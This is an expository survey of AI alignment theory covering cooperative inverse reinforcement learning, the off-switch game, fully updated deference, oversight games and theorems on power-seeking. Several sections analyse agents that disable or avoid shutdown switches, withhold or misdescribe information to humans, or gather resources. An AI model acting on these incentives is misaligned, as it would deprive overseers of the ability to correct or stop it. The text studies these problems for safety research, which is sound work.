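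She can do better. If θ = 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 to her and one of each is worth 1. If she makes two staples, the robot makes 90 more, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, the robot concludes that she values the two equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.02 on her own turn and gains 4.1 on the robot's.

Her best rule follows from the totals. One of each leads to a total of 51, two paperclips to 92θ, and two staples to 92(1 − θ). She should therefore make one of each whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.446 and 0.554. The expected total is then:

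2 × [51 × (51/92 − 1/2) + 46 × (1 − (51/92)²)] ≈ 69.27

The robot still has no reason to change its responses, so this pair of policies is stable. The gain is only 0.27, but even a robot that knew θ from the start would raise the expected total only to 69.28. The human can also make one of each too often. If she did so whenever θ was in the middle third of its range, the expected total would fall to 68.1.

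The example proves that when a robot's learning algorithm assumes that people give expert demonstrations, giving one is not always the best response. Designers of such robots should therefore expect experienced users to violate this assumption to help the robot.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the size of the effect in a simulated navigation task. For the first half of the game, the human steers around a grid while the robot watches. The robot then starts from a random square and has to collect reward alone. The reward on each square depends on how close it is to 3 or 10 landmarks, with weights that only the human knows. An "expert" demonstrator maximizes reward along the way. An "instructive" demonstrator instead chooses the path with the highest value of:

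reward − η × (mismatch)²

The mismatch is the distance between the path's landmark features and the average features the robot would expect from someone with the human's true weights. The number η sets how much the demonstrator cares about teaching. In one example, the expert went straight to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the map. The instructive demonstrator visited both good areas.

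They ran the comparison on 500 random sets of weights and measured regret, the reward the robot loses because it has inferred the weights imperfectly. Hadfield-Menell's doctoral thesis, *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), reports that instructive demonstrations cut average regret from 11.3 to 0.2 with 3 landmarks and from 16.1 to 4.3 with 10. No people took part; a program played the human, using a method designed around the robot's learning algorithm. In a follow-up test, the instructive demonstrator did best when the robot expected the demonstrator to be good but imperfect. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from it, and one that expects perfection can't tell apart the many reward functions for which the same path is optimal.

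### Planning for both players at once

In general, finding the best policies for two players who see different things is extremely hard. The standard model, a decentralized partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP), is NEXP-complete to solve, and general algorithms take doubly exponential time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that CIRL reduces to a POMDP, a planning problem for a single agent that can't see the whole state, so it avoids the worst of this complexity.

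The proof uses an imaginary coordinator who sees everything except θ. At each step, the coordinator tells the robot what to do and gives the human a rule that assigns an action to every possible θ. The human, who knows θ, takes the action the rule assigns to it. A coordinator can reproduce any pair of policies this way, and the two players can carry out any of the coordinator's plans by each working through it separately. The resulting POMDP has |S| × |Θ| hidden states, one for each combination of a world state and a reward parameter, so 100 world states and 10 possible values of θ give 1,000 hidden states.

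An optimal policy for a POMDP depends only on the planner's belief about the hidden state. The coordinator has the same information as the robot, so some optimal pair of policies depends on the past only through the robot's current belief about θ. The belief is therefore a sufficient statistic, meaning that if two histories lead to the same world state and the same belief, the players can act the same way after both. In a general Dec-POMDP, each player keeps making private observations, so the coordinator's hidden state has to include their full history, and the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the length of the game. CIRL avoids this growth because the only private information is θ, which the human learns at the start.

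The reduced problem can still be large, because the coordinator must choose among |A_R| × |A_H|^|Θ| joint actions. In a cooking game in the thesis, each player can prepare bread, meat, tomatoes or nothing, and the human wants either a sandwich or soup. That gives 4 × 4² = 64 joint actions (the thesis misprints this as 32). Hadfield-Menell describes a shortcut, developed with Malayandi Palaniappan, Dhruv Malik and others. Since the human knows everything relevant, the algorithm can work out her best reply for each θ directly and search only over the robot's actions. In a version with two ingredients and three recipes, this reduced the solution time from 395 seconds to 0.11. With four recipes, the standard method ran out of memory. Even so, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues noted in *AssistanceZero* (2025) that researchers had explored assistance games only in simple settings.

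### Where the idea came from

Besides Wiener, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) for the problem's long-term importance and Russell's work on IRL for much of the method, but nothing by MIRI.

The closest precursor from the nonprofit side is Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011). Dewey objected that a reinforcement learner pursues reward even where this diverges from what people want. According to LessWrong's *value learning* entry, he proposed an agent that considers all possible utility functions and weights each by its probability. The robot in the office-supplies game does the same on its turn when it acts on the mean of θ. But Dewey left designers to specify what counts as evidence about the utility function, and none of his paper's eight references concerns IRL. In CIRL the evidence is the human's behaviour, which she chooses knowing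 that the robot will learn from it.

The two lines of work were close enough that readers connected them. *Superintelligence 21*, a post from an online reading group on Bostrom's book, calls Dewey's paper the main text on value learning in AI safety and lists IRL as a related topic. *The Value Learning Problem*, by Soares at MIRI, discusses how a system could learn values from labelled examples and raises questions about systems that model their operators' preferences.

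A closer technical precursor to CIRL came from ordinary AI research. In 2014, Alan Fern and three colleagues studied an assistant that helps someone whose goal it can't observe. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues class that model as a special case of CIRL, but note that Fern's group treated the person as part of the environment, so the person had no incentive to teach the assistant. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) credit the Fern and CIRL papers with first modelling AI assistance mathematically.

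CIRL therefore looks more like a combination of two traditions than a formal version of a nonprofit's proposal. However, citations don't always reveal the motives behind a paper. In an interview on AXRP, a podcast about existential risk from AI, Hadfield-Menell said that part of the motivation was to study the limits on people's ability to communicate their goals, and that this was "not the kind of thing that you could get through peer review in 2015". The paper's funders included the US defence research agency DARPA and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI.

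### What the definition takes for granted

An optimal pair of policies depends on the human and the robot agreeing on what each action means. In the cooking game, the robot starts with meat, which both dishes need. A human who wants soup then prepares tomatoes, and one who wants a sandwich does nothing, because preparing bread would leave the robot unsure. With this convention the players always make the right dish, whereas a robot using ordinary IRL fails up to half the time. But if a cook who wanted soup were merely slow to start, the robot would wrongly infer that they wanted a sandwich. Hadfield-Menell also proves that each player's policy can be the best response to the other's even though a different pair would earn more reward.

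On AXRP, he described an extreme case in which the human uses her moves through a maze to spell out her reward function in binary. This could convey any amount of detail, but if the robot used a slightly different code, it might minimize her utility. Imitation conveys less but is safer, because it relies only on people doing roughly what they want.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study how the two players could develop a convention through repeated play. The human's preference may change every round, but the changes can't depend on how the game goes. The assistant sees the human's action, responds, and then sees the reward. Over many rounds, the players' algorithms earn at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned, minus a shortfall whose average per round becomes negligible. The human's algorithm changes its policy rarely enough for the assistant's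 algorithm to keep up. The researchers also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal, which most computer scientists think they are not. The players don't need to agree on a convention in advance, but the human has to follow an algorithm too.

The prior is another difficulty. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, pointed out that a Bayesian learner can recover from a prior that is wrong by a factor of two, but not from one that excludes the truth. Hadfield-Menell agreed and gave the example of a social network that measures how much people engage with it but not how much they regret doing so. In a related model in his thesis, a robot may keep making mistakes forever if its account of human preferences omits something that matters. *AvE* (2020) avoids the need for a list of candidate goals. Its assistant increases the person's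 "empowerment", her ability to control her surroundings, whatever her goals are.

CIRL also assumes a single human who knows what she wants. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) relaxes the assumption that she knows what she wants by modeling a human who has to try the options to find out which she prefers. Hadfield-Menell compares her to an alien offered tea or coffee for the first time. The robot can infer little from the alien's first choice about what to serve next.

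*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) uses impossibility theorems from voting theory to suggest that when a robot assists several people, they may misrepresent their preferences to steer it. In the paper's model, each person demonstrates a preference by choosing an option, and the robot then maximizes the sum of everyone's payoffs. People who want to mislead the robot must first accept a worse option for themselves, which reduces their incentive to do so.

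### When the players see different things

In CIRL, both players see the whole state of the world. In 2020, Rohin Shah and colleagues defined assistance games more broadly, allowing each player to see only part of it. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues worked out some consequences in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024). These partially observable games are as general as two-player Dec-POMDPs, so they lose CIRL's exponential reduction in complexity.

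An assistant that fully shares the human's goal may also have reason to hide things from her. In one example, she wants to install a piece of software from a list of versions. Only the assistant knows which versions are compatible with her system, and it can't send her a message, only remove entries from the list. In every optimal pair of policies, the assistant removes the incompatible versions. Each removal, taken alone, leaves her with less information, but if she knows the assistant's policy, she can infer from the shortened list which versions will work. Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always an optimal pair that avoids interference, if interference is defined by the assistant's whole policy rather than by single actions. If the assistant can send her unlimited messages without penalty, it doesn't need to remove entries.

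These reassurances depend on the human responding optimally. A person who picks her favourite of the options offered may reveal nothing about the preferences the assistant needs to know. The assistant could then try to learn them by misdescribing the options. For example, it could present one of two similar computers as a different type and use her choice to decide which type to book for her later.

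Human error also gives the assistant a reason to withhold information. Suppose one of two command settings is worth 0 and the other is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A full manual page shows which setting is better and by how much, while a short summary shows only which is better. Emmons and colleagues use a standard model of noisy choice, in which people make more mistakes when the options seem close in value. With the summary, the human always compares an expected 4 with 0, and at one typical noise level her choices are worth about 3.93 on average. With the manual, she often errs when the better setting is worth only 1, and the average falls to about 3.86. The best assistant therefore gives her the summary, even though neither of them has private information.

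## When does an uncertain machine let itself be switched off?

In a CIRL game, the robot treats the human's actions as evidence of what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied one such action, pressing an off switch, in a one-round CIRL game called the off-switch game.

### Three moves and a theorem

The robot has a plan that is worth U to the human. She knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over its possible values. The robot moves first and can carry out the plan without consulting her, tell her the plan and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, she either lets the plan go ahead or presses the switch. Both players receive the same payoff, which is 0 if the robot is switched off.

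| Robot's move | Payoff if the human would allow the plan | Payoff if she would press the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | U | U |
| Propose the plan and wait | U | 0 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Let π(U) be the probability that she allows a plan worth U. The robot's incentive to wait, written Δ, is the expected value of waiting minus the expected value of the best alternative:

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

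A rational human allows the plan if U is at least 0 and stops it otherwise. A robot that waits therefore gets U when U is positive and 0 when U is negative, and neither alternative can do better. The main theorem follows from this. With a rational human, Δ is never negative, and it is positive if the robot thinks both positive and negative values of U are possible. Even a robot that is almost sure its plan is good can do best by waiting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the standard result in decision theory that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision.

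The incentive disappears if the robot already knows U. If U is 0 or more, the best alternative is to act, so Δ = πU − U = −(1 − π)U. If U is negative, the best alternative is to shut down, so Δ = πU. (The paper has these two cases in the wrong order.) Δ is never above 0 in either case, so a robot that is sure of U gains nothing by waiting. Unless U is exactly 0, it loses something if the human might make a mistake.

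The human's choice must also depend on U. If she pressed the switch at random, waiting would be worth some fraction of E[U], which is never better than the best alternative. The agent in Soares and colleagues' model is in roughly this situation, since it has a fixed utility function and learns nothing about it from the button. Compensation can at best make such an agent indifferent to shutdown. In the off-switch game, the robot has a positive reason to keep the switch working, but only under the assumptions that it already aims to serve the human and that she understands its plan. Like safe interruptibility, the game leaves out most of what Soares and colleagues meant by corrigibility.

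### How many mistakes can the human make?

Suppose the plan is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −10 with probability 0.1. Acting at once is worth 9 − 1 = 8. If the human never makes a mistake, waiting is worth 9, because she stops the plan in the bad case. Now suppose that she makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the plan is good or bad. Waiting is then worth:

0.9 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.1 × e × 10 = 9 − 10e

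If a robot's plan is worth 10 when it is good and −10 when it is bad, and being switched off is worth 0, a robot that is 90% confident in its plan expects 8 from acting immediately. Waiting for a human who misjudges the plan with probability e is worth 9 − 10e, so the robot defers only if e is at most 10%. If the robot is 99% confident, acting is worth 9.8 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10e, so the limit falls to 1%. When the possible gain and loss are the same size, the robot defers only to a human who is no more likely to be wrong than it is.

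The robot tolerates more human error when the possible loss is larger. If it has a 1% chance of losing 100 instead of 10, the limit on her error rate rises to about 9%. The robot tolerates less error if taking up the human's attention reduces the payoff. In the original example, it would act at once if asking reduced the payoff by more than 1, even if she never made mistakes.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that some people should not have the switch. A self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child a big red button. For a robot whose belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², they derive:

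Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(correction)

Here π′(U) is the rate at which the human's chance of allowing the plan rises with the plan's value, U, so it measures how closely her choices follow that value. A correction is a choice that overrides the robot's best guess. The robot's incentive to let her decide grows with its uncertainty and her reliability, and shrinks as the plan looks more clearly good or bad.

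Designers can't simply make the robot as uncertain as possible. In the example, suppose the evidence supports 90% confidence but the designer fixes the robot's confidence at 50%. The robot will then defer to a human who is wrong 40% of the time, and will get 5 on average instead of the 8 it could get by acting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that this loss grows when the robot has more actions to choose from.

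Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, extended the calculation to any belief the robot might hold and any pattern of human mistakes. The robot's best move depends on five numbers: the probability that the plan is good, its average value if good, its average value if bad, and the human's reliability in each case. Acting at once is better than waiting if the gains the human would wrongly block outweigh the losses she would rightly prevent. (The paper's main formula has a misprint. It uses her chance of being right about a bad plan, while the proof correctly uses her chance of being wrong.) The project grew out of a MIRIx workshop, one of a series that MIRI supported.

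### Fully updated deference

In the off-switch game, the robot can learn about U only from the human's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this an important limitation, because a robot with another source of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide. In the example, a robot that could discover U by itself would get 9, which is more than it would get by deferring to a human who sometimes makes mistakes.

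Yudkowsky made this possibility into a general objection, the problem of fully updated deference, in the wiki entry *updated deference*. Suppose an AI thinks that one of three very different utility functions is correct, and that people know which one. It begins to pursue one of them and sees its programmers approach the shutdown button. It should conclude that it has chosen the wrong function and let them shut it down, since people pursuing the right goal with moderate skill will do better than an AI pursuing the wrong one. But the AI could also stay on, watch people until it knows which function is correct, and then pursue it more skilfully than they could. If it foresees this, it has a reason to avoid shutdown now.

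Removing this option is difficult. If people's behaviour reveals the correct utility function, the AI can learn it by watching them. If their behaviour reveals nothing, the AI has no reason to think they would do better without the AI. If some uncertainty remains that no observation could resolve, the AI will eventually act on the average of the remaining possibilities, which amounts to having a fixed utility function.

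None of this would be a problem if the AI were sure to learn the right values. Yudkowsky agrees that a designer who could guarantee that could let the AI improve itself at any speed. But he worries that nobody knows how to write down such a starting point, so the AI may finish learning with the wrong values and no remaining reason to listen to people. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a blog post that presents the argument as MIRI's response to CHAI, imagines an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour and needs to learn only what that colour is.

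The theorem still holds despite the objection. With a rational human and a correct prior, Δ stays at 0 or above however much the robot learns. But Δ shrinks towards 0 as the robot becomes more confident, so a sufficiently confident robot will not defer even to a very reliable human. In the example, a robot that is 99.9% confident will not defer if her error rate is above 0.1%.

A robot also can't always learn a human's goal by watching her. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) examines a robot that infers the goal by standard inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). The robot can't become certain of her goal from an action that would also be among the best choices under a different goal. Suppose the action is the only best choice under her real goal, but is tied with one other action for best under the other goal. A robot that started with even odds between the two goals would then be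 only 67% confident in the real one.

### When the robot's model is wrong

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), Ryan Carey built examples in which a programming error removes a machine's incentive to defer. Carey was then an assistant research fellow at MIRI, which announced the paper as a response to the off-switch game.

Carey's robot chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a risky option worth 2 − 52θ. Only the human knows θ, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky option is worth either 2 or −50. The robot's reward function also has a 10% chance of containing a sign error. A robot with this error calculates that the risky option is worth 2 + 52θ, which is more than 1 for either value of θ, so it takes the risk whatever the human recommends. The error coincides with θ = 1 in 5% of cases, which contribute −2.5 to the game's expected value. The other 95% contribute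 at most 1.9, since no outcome is worth more than 2, so the expected value is negative whatever the human does.

Carey then adds a shutdown button and varies how the robot responds to it.

| Design | What a faulty robot does | Best expected value for the human |
|---|---|---|
| The robot decides whether to obey the button | Ignores it | Below 0 |
| Fixed code makes the robot obey | Shuts down when told | 0.9 |
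| Fixed code, but the robot can avoid the situation where the button works | Avoids it | Below 0 |
| Fixed code and a large reward for shutting down | Shuts down, but so does a sound robot | 0 |
| Fixed code and utility indifference, if avoiding the button costs a little | Shuts down when told | Above 0 |
| Fixed code and utility indifference, if avoiding the button pays a little | Avoids it | Below 0 |

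The theorem does not cover these cases because it assumes that the robot's beliefs about the human's reward are correct. Designers could make the robot's prior allow for sign errors, but as Carey points out, the robot would then have to be uncertain about everything that could possibly matter, and no computer can reason about all possible worlds and values. Because a shutdown button is supposed to work even when everything else has failed, he wants it to depend on one small module whose code people can verify, in a robot that has no incentive to remove the module and some incentive to keep it. Carey does not know how to build such a robot. A robot that was exactly indifferent to shutdown would have no basis for choosing, but if it resolved every tie by deferring, it would lose the autonomy that made it useful.

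Four months earlier, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues at Berkeley had argued in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) that complete obedience is the wrong aim. They compared a robot that follows every order with one that uses the orders to infer what the human wants. They proved that the second robot does at least as well on average if its model is correct, and that the best possible robot obeys every order only if the human is rational. For example, a self-driving car should give up control to an owner who thinks it is going too fast in the snow, but not to a child who turns on manual mode by accident.

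Milli and colleagues also studied robots with incorrect models. Their robot scores each action by a weighted sum of its features, where the weights represent the human's preferences. Suppose three actions have the features (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). No weights make the middle action better than both of the others. If that action is to stop, the robot cannot interpret an order to stop as sensible, and it may never obey.

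In their simulations, a robot whose model lacked features the human cared about was less obedient than it should have been, while one whose model had extra, irrelevant features was more obedient. They recommend giving robots richer models than seem necessary, so that any errors favour obedience. They also recommend maximum likelihood, a simple estimation method that nearly always leads a robot with a good model to follow the first order. If a robot using it often disagrees with early orders, that suggests its model is missing something, and the robot can respond by obeying.

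Carey objects that checking for one kind of error leaves the robot exposed to others. Both papers still conclude that robots with imperfect models should not have full discretion to disobey. They disagree about whether obedience to a shutdown order should depend on the robot's inferences at all.

### Agents that would rather not learn

The link between deference and the value of information has weak points. In 1967, I. J. Good proved that free information never makes a decision worse in expectation if the agent maximizes expected utility and is certain to revise its beliefs by the standard Bayesian rule. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025), the philosopher Sven Neth questions both conditions. He explains that an agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes may prefer not to learn, because evidence is sometimes misleading. An agent that works with ranges of probabilities instead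 of exact ones may also avoid information.

Exact Bayesian updating is too hard to compute in general, and a sophisticated agent would know that its own updating might go wrong. Neth argues that if the agent gives any probability to such an error, then in some situations it does best to refuse free information. His argument does not show that these situations are common. Neth also grants that nothing in the design of current AI systems obviously corresponds to the decision rules that he and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues discuss.

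His other argument is that a person's answer can be misleading. An assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice, and thinks its value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. On average, booking at once is worth 40 and asking first is worth 40.5. But Alice might mishear the question or deceive herself about what she wants. If there is more than about a 1.2% chance that her answer will be misleading, Rob does better to book without asking.

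Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already allowed for human error, but Neth draws two further conclusions from it. One is that an agent can value learning without valuing deference. If Alice's answer has a 2% chance of being misleading, deferring to it is worth about 39.7 to Rob. Hearing her answer and then deciding for himself is worth 40, because he would book the hotel whatever she said.

The other conclusion is that if deference depends on the robot's prior, designers must specify that prior correctly. This is presumably just as hard as writing down a correct reward function, the task the game was meant to spare them. Neth accepts Milli and colleagues' point that disobeying a mistaken human can be reasonable, but only if the robot starts from reasonable beliefs. He borrows Russell's example of a plan that would stop climate change but permanently turn the sky orange. High stakes make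 a robot more willing to ask, as in the example with a possible loss of 100, but only if the robot recognizes that people might object to an orange sky.

### When the assistant knows something too

The human in the original game knows everything relevant to the decision. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2025), Garber, Subramani and colleagues let each player see only part of the situation. They find that the assistant may bypass the switch even when the human is perfectly rational.

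In their main example, a person asks an assistant to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the code it wrote is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| Payoff from running the code | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
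| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, she learns nothing from the question. With version 1.0 she refuses, because the average payoff from running the code is −1, and with version 2.0 she agrees, because the average is 2. The average payoff over the four combinations is then (0 + 0 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1. They do best if the assistant runs legacy code at once and asks only about modern code. When it asks, she can infer that the code is modern and refuse if she has version 1.0. This raises the average payoff to (3 + 0 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75.

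If the human knows everything the assistant knows, at least one optimal arrangement has the assistant always defer, which generalizes the 2017 theorem. The same is true if the assistant can tell her everything it has seen. When neither condition holds, giving her more information can make the assistant defer less. Garber and colleagues describe a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0 in which she at first sees only whether the version begins with 1 or 2. The assistant then does best to ask every time, for an average payoff of 1. Once she can see the full version number, it does best to ask about one type of code and run the other immediately, which raises the average to 1.33. A limited increase in the number of messages the assistant can send may also make it defer less.

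By definition, the assistant's behaviour in these games gives the human the highest possible expected payoff. Garber and colleagues argue that this behaviour may still be a problem, because a payoff function may not capture everything the human cares about, and a designer may want to accept a lower payoff in return for more deference. Their examples prove that these effects are possible but don't show how often they would arise in practice.

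### Oversight that takes time

Oversight takes human attention, and most assistants make more than one decision. In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) model both facts as a game with many steps. At each step, an existing AI system proposes an action. A control layer chooses whether to "play" the action or "ask" about it, while the human chooses whether to "trust" the system or "oversee" it. The human can change the action or shut the system down only if the control layer asks and she has chosen to oversee.

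Overman and Bayati prove that, under certain conditions, if the AI gains by switching from asking to playing in some state, the human does not lose. Their proof requires the game to have a "potential", a single function that changes by exactly as much as a player's own value when that player alone changes its policy. If the AI gains by playing, the potential rises by the same amount. The human's value changes by that amount plus a separate term, which they assume is never negative. In effect, they assume the human gets no benefit from questions in themselves.

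The simplest way to meet these conditions is to give both players the same reward, but then the AI's gain is the human's gain by definition. The shared reward they use includes a large penalty for unsafe actions and small penalties for asking and overseeing. Someone must still specify which actions are unsafe, and a mistake would raise Carey's problem again. They also prove a weaker guarantee for rewards that are nearly the same. If each player's reward can differ from the shared one by up to κ per step, a switch that benefits the AI could lower the human's total reward by as much as 4κ/(1 − γ), which is 400κ when γ = 0.99.

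They tested the game in a grid world where lava had been added to block a route the AI had already learned. A program played the human and, when it intervened, chose at random among the moves that avoided the lava. Unsafe moves fell from about 15% to zero within 2,500 rounds of training, and both players came to intervene about 28% of the time. In a second test, language models with about 30 billion parameters played both the AI and the human in 144 tasks, such as giving guests access to a smart lock, and training reduced safety violations.

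In *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, Tong (2026) gives both players private information, as Garber and colleagues do, and asks what happens if the human does not treat the robot's question as a warning. In Tong's example, a warehouse robot detects that a shelf bracket is about to give way. Picking an item from the shelf at high speed is worth −840 to the operator if the bracket is faulty and +430 if it is sound. She can't see the sensor readings and thinks there is a 30% chance of a fault, so she expects a payoff of 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 and would approve the action if the robot asked. Asking would reduce the payoff by 100 without changing her decision, so the robot picks the item without asking, and the stack falls.

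If both players understood that the robot asks only when it has found a fault, the operator would stop it when it asked. The robot does not know how much she cares about such accidents, and thinks there is a 50% chance that she would want to prevent this one. Even so, the convention is worth 0.3 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96 more on average than never asking. Without the convention, she would intervene only if she already thought a fault was more than about 34% likely.

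Over repeated rounds, the operator can learn to be more cautious from seeing stacks fall and from the robot's questions. If the robot asks only about faulty shelves, one question is enough to change her response in the next round. If it asked about every shelf, its questions would not warn her of a fault.

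## Do most goals make power-seeking optimal?

The off-switch game covers one kind of goal, serving a human whose wishes the robot has to learn. Omohundro and Bostrom claimed that almost any goal would give a capable agent reason to protect itself and gather resources. To test that claim, researchers have to compare many goals in the same environment.

MIRI's own attempt did not make such a comparison. In November 2015 MIRI announced a resource model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a Berkeley doctoral student and MIRI associate, and Nate Soares, its executive director. The model's simplest theorem shows only that an agent loses nothing by taking a self-financing "cheap lunch" from a region it is indifferent to. A second theorem shows that every optimal strategy takes resources from the region if a cheap lunch there would make possible a plan with more utility than the agent could get elsewhere without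 the region's resources.

By a third theorem, an agent that cares a little about the region can still take its resources. Suppose the agent can get 100 units of utility elsewhere without those resources and 120 with them. It takes them if the state of the region can change its utility by less than 20.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a toy universe of bits, in which the agent's goal is to have as many 1s as possible. The agent can burn a bit, destroying it to release a unit of energy, and can spend a unit of energy to flip a bit. If the bits in the region where people live don't count toward the goal, and there are enough 0s elsewhere to flip, every optimal strategy burns all or all but one of the region's bits. If they do count, the agent flips the region's 0s to 1s or burns them, leaving at most one 0. In both cases, the agent changes how people had arranged the region.

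The model assumes that the agent knows the result of every action and can find the best strategy. It also places the agent outside the universe it acts on. Self-preservation therefore has no natural place in the model, although a modeller could add it by having some state of a region remove the agent's useful actions. Each theorem applies to a single utility function that meets its conditions, and none shows what share of utility functions meet them.

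### Measuring power

Turner and colleagues set out to count how many goals make power-seeking optimal. They start with a Markov decision process without rewards, to describe what an agent can do separately from its goals. Their basic object is the visit distribution, which lists the expected number of visits to each state for a given policy and starting state, with a visit t steps from now weighted by γ^t.

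With γ = 0.9, the chess robot that always plays makes about 5.26 discounted visits to the state in which it is on and its switch works, and 4.74 to the state in which it is off. If it disables the switch at once, it makes 1 visit to the first state and 9 to the state in which it is on for good. The visits total 10 in both cases, which is 1/(1 − γ). Turner and colleagues let reward depend only on the state, so they can calculate a policy's value by multiplying the discounted visits to each state by the reward there and adding the results. They represent the agent's options at a state s by F(s), the set of all visit distributions available from s.

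They then borrow a definition from philosophy, on which power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. The obvious way to measure it is to draw reward functions from some distribution D, work out the value of the optimal policy for each, and take the average. They make two corrections to this average, and write the result in capitals:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V* is the optimal value for the reward function R, and E is the average over D. The first correction subtracts R(s), the reward for the agent's current state, because the agent cannot control it. The second multiplies by (1 − γ)/γ, because optimal values usually grow without limit as γ approaches 1, which would make a patient agent seem powerful anywhere. Without the present step, the discounted visits add up to γ/(1 − γ), or 9 when γ = 0.9, so the multiplication turns the total into an average reward per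 visit.

Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently at random between 0 and 1. An agent that has been permanently shut down has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one draw. An agent that can stay where it is or move permanently to a second state has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws. If it can visit the second state but must return immediately, its POWER is about 0.59 at γ = 0.9.

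These numbers depend on D. If D contains only the reward function that gives 1 for being shut down and 0 for everything else, shutdown has the highest POWER. To say that shutdown generally leaves an agent with less power, Turner and colleagues needed a way to compare reward functions without favouring one choice of D.

### What "most" means

Suppose an agent can move to any of three states (shutdown, A or B) and will then stay there forever. The rewards 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to the states in six ways.

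| Shutdown | A | B | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Shutdown |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Shutdown |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | A |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | A |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | B |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | B |

Shutdown is best in 2 of the 6 orderings. With n alternatives and n + 1 distinct rewards, shutdown has the highest reward in n! of the (n + 1)! orderings, or 1 in every n + 1. With 99 alternatives, that is 1%.

Swapping rewards gives the same result, and this argument also works for cases too large to list. In any ordering where shutdown is best, swapping shutdown's reward with A's produces an ordering where A is best, and swapping it with B's produces one where B is best. No two of these swaps produce the same ordering, so at least twice as many orderings favour staying on as favour shutdown.

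Turner and colleagues define "most" by counting permutations. They take a reward function, or a distribution over reward functions, and list every version that results from permuting the states. A comparison holds for most reward functions if, whichever function they start from, at least as many versions agree with it as disagree. The definition doesn't require knowing how likely each goal is. But it gives every permutation equal weight, and Turner and colleagues note that designers, who try to specify good reward functions, may be more likely to choose some permutations than others.

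In a realistic environment, the options are visit distributions, and nobody can list them all, so Turner and colleagues look for a symmetry instead. One set of options contains a copy of another if swapping some pairs of states turns every option in the second set into an option in the first. In their main example, an agent at a junction can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right, or shut down, and it can't come back. Each room has an entrance and two other spots. On the right, the agent can stay at either spot or move between them. On the left, it can stay at one spot but has to leave the other as soon as it arrives. Swapping each left-hand place with its right-hand counterpart turns every left-hand route into a right-hand route. The right-hand options therefore contain a copy of the left-hand ones. They also include staying at the counterpart of the spot the agent has to leave,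 which no left-hand route matches.

### The two theorems

The first theorem covers every discount factor. Suppose the options after action a contain a copy of the options after action b.

- If the agent can't get back to its present state after b, then for most reward distributions a leads to at least as much POWER as b.
- If the agent can reach the states that follow a and b only by taking one of those two actions now (or an equivalent one), then for most reward distributions a is at least as likely as b to be optimal.

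The reverse statements are false when action a also offers an option that lies outside the copy and is the single best one for some reward function. The agent therefore tends to go right instead of left at the junction. On AXRP, Turner gave the everyday example of calling a friend before a shopping trip, either to ask for a lift or to tell him to get out of your life. If you tell him to get out of your life, you can still do most of what you could have done after asking for a lift, but not the things that need one.

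This theorem is hard to use because it requires an exact symmetry. It doesn't even rank shutdown below the rooms at the junction, although Thorstad applies it that way in his summary. The agent shuts down in one step and stays there, but it has to pass through a room's entrance before it can settle anywhere in the room, and no relabelling of states removes that extra step.

For shutdown, Turner and colleagues rely on a second theorem, about agents that maximize their average reward per step over an unlimited future. That average depends only on the state, or cycle of states, in which the agent ends up, not on rewards along the way. If one set of possible endings contains a copy of another, and neither set shares states with the other endings worth considering, then for most reward distributions the agent is at least as likely to prefer an ending in the larger set. So the agent tends not to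 end up in any particular state if there are at least two others it could stay in. Because the agent can't leave shutdown once it enters, it can avoid ending there only by never entering.

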